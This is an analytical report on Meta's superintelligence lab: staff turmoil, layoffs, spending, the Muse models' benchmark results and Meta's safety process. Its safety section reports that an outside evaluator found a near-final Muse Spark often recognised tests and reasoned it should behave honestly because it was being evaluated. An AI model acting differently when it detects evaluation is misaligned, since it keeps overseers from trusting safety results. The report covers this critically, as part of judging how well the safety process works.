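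LeCun may not have known this firsthand. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he would still have heard a good deal, but "fudged a little bit" is too vague to show which scores were affected or who decided to change them.

LeCun said Zuckerberg was "really upset", "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization". He added that many people had left and that more would. Zuckerberg put it more mildly in October 2026, but he also said he had been unhappy with Llama 4 and ready to rebuild the team. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's new leadership and Zuckerberg was defending it, so their agreement is strong evidence that Llama 4 prompted the overhaul.

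### LeCun on Wang and on language models

LeCun reported to Cox before the overhaul and to Wang afterwards. He called Wang "young" and "inexperienced", and said he had no experience of research or of "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher". This matters because good AI researchers can easily find work elsewhere, and a leader who misjudges what they care about will lose them even if he pays them well. LeCun himself, for example, had joined in 2013 on condition that he could keep his university post, stay out of California and make the new lab's research public.

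LeCun also gave Wang some credit: "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know." He said Wang did not tell him what to do, though he added that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do. This fits Wang's description of himself as a coach. But Wang was LeCun's superior only briefly (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*), so LeCun had little time to see how Wang managed.

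Zuckerberg had chosen Wang largely for his ability to recruit, and Wang helped bring in dozens of researchers from rival labs. So LeCun was wrong if he meant that Wang couldn't attract researchers, although Meta's money makes it hard to tell how much Wang contributed. Hiring them also doesn't show that he could keep them. Asked about Meta's reported offers of $100 million, LeCun said only that "the future will say" whether they were a good idea. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews with current and former employees and with Wang's associates, reported that by June 2026 Wang had "begun to eke out results" while facing criticism of his experience and difficult internal politics.

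LeCun disagreed most deeply with Meta about what it should build. He called language models "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence" and described the new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled". Text alone, he argues, can't teach a system enough about the physical world. He wants to build world models, which learn from video and spatial data to predict what will happen next and can use those predictions to plan. Zuckerberg liked this work, LeCun said, but staying had become politically difficult, and some of the likely uses, such as jet engines and heavy industry, did not interest Meta.

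LeCun had an obvious reason to call the alternative a dead end, because he was raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company built on this idea. But he had held the view for years while working at Meta, so he didn't invent it for investors. His tone about Meta changed more than his scientific views did. In spring 2025, when he still worked there, he had called the departures from FAIR a "new beginning".

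A writer at Semafor agreed with LeCun that scaling up language models would not lead to superintelligence, and called that view "more or less consensus". But the writer argued that this hardly matters, because the models are useful anyway and Meta's "superintelligence" label is "really just marketing". The claim of consensus is less credible now, because language models have become far more capable and many researchers expect them to improve much further. The argument about usefulness remains more convincing, at least for a company that wants to sell assistants.

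LeCun's complaint that the generative AI group was too cautious could explain why Meta had fallen behind OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. His view of language models does not explain why Llama 4 disappointed, since those companies were building language models too.

### Tian and the researchers who lost their jobs

Tian led a research team that Wang cut in October 2025. He wrote on X that it was embarrassing to admit to being laid off. Some people online argued that the teams deserved the cuts because they had not produced a good reasoning model from Llama 3, and because Llama 4 had then disappointed. One wrote, in a since-deleted post, that DeepSeek had managed with Llama 3 what more than 600 people at Meta could not. Tian answered with a row of question marks and objected that Meta had discarded him after he did the dirty work, according to Wallstreetcn's *Meta layoffs follow-up*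 (2025).

The article describes mobilization, reorganization, "firefighting" and then layoffs, which suggests that the dirty work was an attempt to rescue Llama 4. If so, Tian's complaint is strong, because managers who move researchers onto a failing project and later judge them by its outcome are punishing the people who came to help. Doing so would also teach the remaining staff to avoid the next troubled project.

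Tian had just lost his job and was defending his reputation in front of possible employers, several of whom replied to his posts with offers. But he knew Meta well. He said he received eight months' severance pay, which implies roughly a decade of service under the company's formula.

Tian also apologized publicly to Jiaxun Cui, a new recruit he had written a recommendation for. Cui was supposed to work on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Instead there was "endless departmental restructuring", and Meta laid Cui off within months. Another graduate, Zhiwen Jiang, had joined on 18 August, the day before Wang announced the four groups, to work on training and evaluating the Meta AI assistant. Nine weeks later, Jiang posted about being laid off, and SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* reproduced the message.

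Jiang could not have contributed to Llama 4, which Meta released four months before he arrived, so past failures do not explain every cut. Talent density is also a poor explanation, since nine weeks is very little time to judge a new graduate. Meta more likely cut whole teams or types of job, including Jiang's.

### Anonymous reports of rivalry

Industry insiders told Chinese media that Meta's AI organization was already bloated when the newcomers arrived, and that research teams such as FAIR had long competed covertly with product teams for computing power. Wallstreetcn doesn't name these insiders or say whether they worked at Meta, so their claim deserves less weight than LeCun's or Tian's. It is still plausible, because researchers need chips to test ideas, and a company that is behind its rivals will be tempted to give most of its chips to the next release.

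The overhaul created a new divide between TBD Lab and everyone else. In September 2025, a journalist visited the lab for Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* and found Wang, Friedman and a couple of dozen researchers next to Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required special badge access. Three months later, the New York Times headline *Meta's new A.I. superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* suggested that both the newcomers and the staff they had overtaken had grievances.

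Neither LeCun nor Tian gave pay as the reason for his complaint. The large pay gap gave the older teams an obvious reason for resentment, but it isn't evidence of how they felt. In October, Meta laid off people from those teams while sparing recruits whose pay packages, according to SlashGear, surpassed those of NBA athletes.

### People, structure or direction

Zuckerberg and Wang put most of the blame on staffing, believing that Meta had too many people and too few of the best ones. This is partly supported by the fact that most of the original Llama team had left by the time Llama 4 disappointed. But those researchers had been good enough to build Llama and then get jobs at Mistral or Anthropic. Meta had the talent and failed to keep it, so its structure or management must also have been at fault, unless rivals paid more.

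LeCun and the anonymous insiders have the better explanation of that earlier failure. Teams that compete for chips and ignore one another's ideas will waste good researchers, and hiring better ones doesn't fix that. Wang seems to have accepted part of this explanation, because his August structure was supposed to bring FAIR's ideas into TBD Lab's models. But each reorganization also interrupts the research it is supposed to speed up, as Tian experienced.

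Wang helped set MSL's direction as well as hiring people to build a better Llama. He told Senra that he and Friedman had helped write Zuckerberg's statement on personal superintelligence, and that in early 2026 MSL made personal agents a priority while much of the industry was chasing Anthropic in coding. That was a product decision and didn't answer LeCun's scientific objection. In little more than a year, Meta also replaced many of its researchers, regrouped its teams and sharply increased its spending on computing. Even if its later models are much better than Llama 4, their quality can't show which of those changes was responsible.

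## What can be counted: staff, money and models

### Departures from MSL in summer 2025

By 29 August 2025, two months after Zuckerberg founded MSL, one person had left TBD Lab. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold confirmed to Field that this was Ethan Knight, who had stayed less than a month. Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal were also said to have left, but they had never started jobs there. Rohan Varma and Chaya Nayak left Meta from other parts of MSL. Nayak, director of product management for generative AI, went to OpenAI.

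Meta lost more of its longer-serving staff. Quartz reported that several members of AGI Foundations left around 15 August, a vesting date, when employees receive shares they have earned. People who have already decided to quit often wait for such a date, so the timing does little to show whether Wang's reorganization four days later played a part.

Departure counts also leave out people who chose not to join. AI workers told Field that some researchers had turned down Meta, and TBD Lab in particular, because they wanted an employer whose values matched their own.

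None of the people Field names was among the 11 hires in Zuckerberg's June memo. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many of the 11 were still at Meta in December 2026. Such a count would be a good test of LeCun's doubts about how well Wang understands researchers.

### Arrivals and exits in 2026

The best-known departure since then is that of Andrew Tulloch, who told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving, less than a year after he joined TBD Lab. Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion, if he earned the largest bonuses and the shares did very well. He turned it down and joined a few months later for an undisclosed sum, according to *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said Tulloch had put off his departure until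 Meta launched the Muse assistant on 8 September. His reasons for leaving aren't public.

Two weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz, who, like Tulloch, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Metz left OpenAI for that company in 2024, returned to OpenAI in early 2026, and then moved to Meta to work directly under Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Given how often he has changed employers, he may not stay long at Meta either.

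Meta hired whole teams as well as individuals. In March 2026 the founders and staff of Dreamer, a startup that helped people create their own AI agents, joined MSL under Wang, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026). Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team for Google's Gemini models, had reportedly moved to TBD Lab by June, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*.

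MSL could still recruit well-known researchers a year after its founding. But if Wang is right that a few people produce most of the value, counting arrivals and exits is a poor way to measure how MSL is doing, because losing one of those people could matter more than gaining ten others.

### The four groups and the layoffs of May 2026

At least two of Wang's four groups survived into summer 2026. Wang still led TBD Lab in September, and Rob Fergus still ran FAIR in June, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Nat Friedman was still an MSL executive with senior researchers reporting to him, so the product group probably survived in some form too. It is less clear what became of MSL Infra or whether Aparna Ramani still led it.

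TBD Lab and FAIR have kept their names and leaders for about a year, while AGI Foundations lasted 12 weeks. This is a modest point in favor of the August 2025 structure. FAIR lost LeCun and some of the 600 jobs that Meta cut in October 2025, but Meta was still sending it senior people in June 2026, when it assigned the AI security researcher Sanmi Koyejo to work under Fergus.

In May 2026 Meta laid off about 10 percent of its employees. Around the same time, it also reassigned 20 to 30 percent of the engineers on infrastructure and product teams to labeling data for AI training. Gergely describes both moves in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, drawing on a Reuters investigation of the plan behind them. Zuckerberg and his deputies had drawn up the plan, "Project OT", in January. It aimed to shrink many teams by 60 percent, replacing teams of 10 to 20 people with groups of three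 to five, and to have AI do much of the work. The night before the May layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round in November.

Reuters quotes an internal document that calls these small groups "talent-dense", so Meta's leaders were now applying to the whole company an idea Zuckerberg had first defended for superintelligence research. Gergely argues that it suits ordinary engineering badly, partly because a team needs at least six engineers to share emergency duty properly, and a team of four is in trouble when two are away. Gergely is openly hostile to Meta's management, but this objection doesn't depend on that. Meta had a string of embarrassing outages and failures in this period, including one that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address.

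Gergely gives no figure for layoffs inside MSL. The transfers probably helped MSL by supplying labor to train its models, and hurt the teams that lost engineers. The transfers also make MSL's headcount a poor guide to how many people worked on its models.

### Spending on computing and on researchers

Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Witman. The 2026 forecast is 1.8 to 2 times the 2025 total and 57 to 64 percent of Meta's annual revenue, which Gergely puts at $228 billion. Investors reacted badly each time Meta raised the forecast.

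Capital spending pays for long-lived assets, which for Meta are mostly data centers and the machines in them. It excludes most salaries and the $14.3 billion Meta invested in Scale AI. It covers the whole company, including the computers that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, so we can't tell from it how much Meta spent on MSL.

Morgan Stanley's analysts worried about pay instead. In a note of 18 August 2025, which Quartz quotes, they wrote that the stock Meta and Google were offering AI researchers might lead to breakthroughs "with massive value creation" or might "dilute shareholder value without any clear innovation gains". When a company pays staff in new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the business.

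A rough calculation suggests that pay was the smaller gamble. Suppose that all 50 or so of the researchers Meta recruited by August 2025 had received $300 million over four years, the disputed figure that some reports gave for certain packages:

50 × $300 million ÷ 4 years = $3.75 billion a year

That is about 5 percent of Meta's capital spending in 2025. Most recruits presumably got much less, though the offer Tulloch turned down was far larger. If the analysts worried that Meta was paying too much for uncertain results, they had more reason to worry about its data centers. But the two costs are connected, because Zuckerberg hired these people partly to decide how to use the computing power, and a bad decision about a large training run could waste more than any one researcher's pay.

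### The Muse models

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after its founding. Meta described it as "small and fast by design" and as a trial of methods for larger models (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis, which had early access, scored it at 52 on its Intelligence Index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Muse Spark*, 2026). The Decoder notes that Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13 on the same index, and that Muse Spark was weaker on tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

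Some of that jump came from adding reasoning, which Llama 4 lacked and Meta's main rivals had offered for at least a year. It is still a big improvement for a single release.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July (Weiss, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, 2026) and version 1.3 on 2 September. Wang called version 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Its strongest setting ranked third on the index, behind two Claude models, but only Meta's partners could use that setting at first (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026).

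On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. By 9 November it had also released Muse Ember, a much cheaper model. In the table, "max" means that the tester let the model reason for as long as its settings allow.

| Version tested | Released in 2026 | Score | Index version | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 52 | Before v5 | Users of Meta AI |
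| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 2 September | 62 | Before v5 | Meta's partners |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 56 | Before v5 | Subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding agent |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 12 October | 44 | v5 | Paying developers |
| Muse Ember (max) | By 9 November | 36 | v5 | Paying developers and users of Muse Code |

Models' scores have fallen as the index has become harder, so only scores from the same version are comparable. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, with two new benchmarks and harder versions of three others. *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now lists an estimated score of 31 for the original Muse Spark, which had scored 52. Earlier revisions had already lowered Maverick's score from 49, at its release in April 2025, to 18.

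At launch, Muse Wonder Full tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53, and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). But small leads like these depend on the choice of tests. Two weeks later, on version 5, GPT-6 Astra at its max setting scored 57, one point behind Opus 5.5.

The ordinary Muse Wonder did much worse on version 5, scoring 44 according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). When the new version came out, at least seven models had already scored higher, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released after Muse Wonder, has since scored 65.

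### Whether Meta reached the frontier

In June 2025 Zuckerberg aimed to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Muse Wonder, the first MSL model that Meta calls frontier-class, came out more than 15 months later, which might just meet that target. Artificial Analysis had already called Muse Spark frontier-class in April 2026, within a year of his statement.

Meta probably reached the frontier in 2026, if that means the leading group of models, either with Muse Spark in April or with version 1.3 in September. By December, it had still not matched the best model available. The 21-point gap between Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 somewhat overstates how far behind Meta was, because Muse Wonder is the weaker of Meta's two October models. But it is the one outside developers can build on, and it was 14 points behind the leader when version 5 came out, only 15 days after Muse Wonder's release.

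Muse Ember may matter more to Meta's business, because a company that wants to give an assistant to billions of people needs a cheap model, even if it is far less capable than the best ones. Muse Ember costs $0.14 per task on the index, about a fiftieth of what Muse Wonder costs, and it matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the price. It has less factual knowledge than similar models and declines to answer 64 percent of the questions on one knowledge test, though it also makes up fewer answers as a result.

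People downloaded the Muse assistant 2.5 million times in about two weeks after its American launch in September, according to figures Witman cites from the research firm Sensor Tower. That is some early evidence of demand and a good start for a new app, but it is tiny next to the billion monthly users Meta reported for its older assistant.

### Which models have open weights

Muse Spark was the first model Meta released without open weights, the files that let outsiders run and modify a model themselves. Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are also closed. But on 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta trained it to imitate a larger model, a method called distillation.

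Wang also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* attributes the change to a surge in the cost of running AI and to businesses wanting more control over their models. By November, Artificial Analysis was testing a model called Muse Spark Open, probably the one Wang had promised. So Meta now gives away smaller or older models and keeps its best ones closed, which fits both reasons Zuckerberg gave in July 2025 for holding models back.

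### What the old teams might have built

Meta did much better with Muse Spark than with Llama 4, but this doesn't show that the reorganizations helped, because nobody can observe what AGI Foundations would have built with the same money if Wang had left it alone.

The old team may well have improved too. Zuckerberg ordered the overhaul right after an unusually disappointing release. Very bad results are partly bad luck, so the next result is usually better even if the company's response did nothing. The old team was also already working on reasoning, and DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025. Computing power also makes a large difference to any lab.

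The old team might also have produced a worse model than Llama 4. It had failed to finish Behemoth, and most of the researchers behind the first Llama had left. It might not have received as much money, since Zuckerberg asked Wang for reassurance before committing to the largest sums. If the new team persuaded him to spend, the extra computing power was partly an effect of the reorganization and shouldn't count as a separate cause.

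Meta's rise to fourth place in April 2026 is better evidence of the reorganization's effect than its rise from 18 points to 52, because a ranking accounts for the progress that every lab was making. However, the change in rank still mixes the effects of structure, recruits and chips. Staff retention is also hard to attribute to the new structure. TBD Lab's early retention looks good, but the lab was new and its members were extremely well paid. The old teams never had those terms, so it is unknown how many people they would have kept with them.

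### Safety staff and documents

Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo named nobody to run safety, but by July 2026 MSL had people working on it full time. A "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" in MSL and an AI security team wrote the safety report for Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta, 2026). Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It isn't clear which of the four groups these two teams belong to. The Trust team that Wang placed under Friedman in 2025 probably handles misuse of a more everyday kind.

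Meta has also published much more about catastrophic risk than it did in Zuckerberg's letter. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the day Meta released Muse Spark, announced a stricter version of the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, which are set out in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. Meta's staff first describe ways someone could cause a catastrophe, then judge how much a model would contribute to each. If a model reaches the "critical" level and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company must take measures it set out in advance.

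Meta tested Muse Spark for three kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model. It judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in the Meta AI assistant, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the same risk ratings to a version in which several agents reason in parallel. Muse Spark 1.1 was more worrying because it reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards reduced every risk to "moderate or lower".

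Meta wrote the rules, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model, so these documents are better evidence that it has a safety process than that the process works. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that a near-final version of Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. This makes reassuring results harder to trust, especially on loss of control, where the question is how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

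In October 2025, Meta cut risk-review staff outside MSL. The cuts may have weakened checks on Meta's products, but they don't show that MSL had fewer safety researchers.

In June 2026 MSL hired the three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a startup that tests and protects AI systems. The best known was Dawn Song, a leading computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who became a vice president of AI research. Song and Bo Li reported to Friedman, whose main job was turning models into products, and Koyejo joined FAIR.

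On 2 October Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, presumably including Song. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said MSL remained focused on safety (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Stone's explanation may be true, and a failed hire doesn't prove that a company neglects safety. But Zuckerberg has argued that AI companies, not outside regulators, should decide how fast to develop the technology (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*). That position depends on companies employing strong safety experts, and Meta kept the Virtue AI staff for little more than three months.
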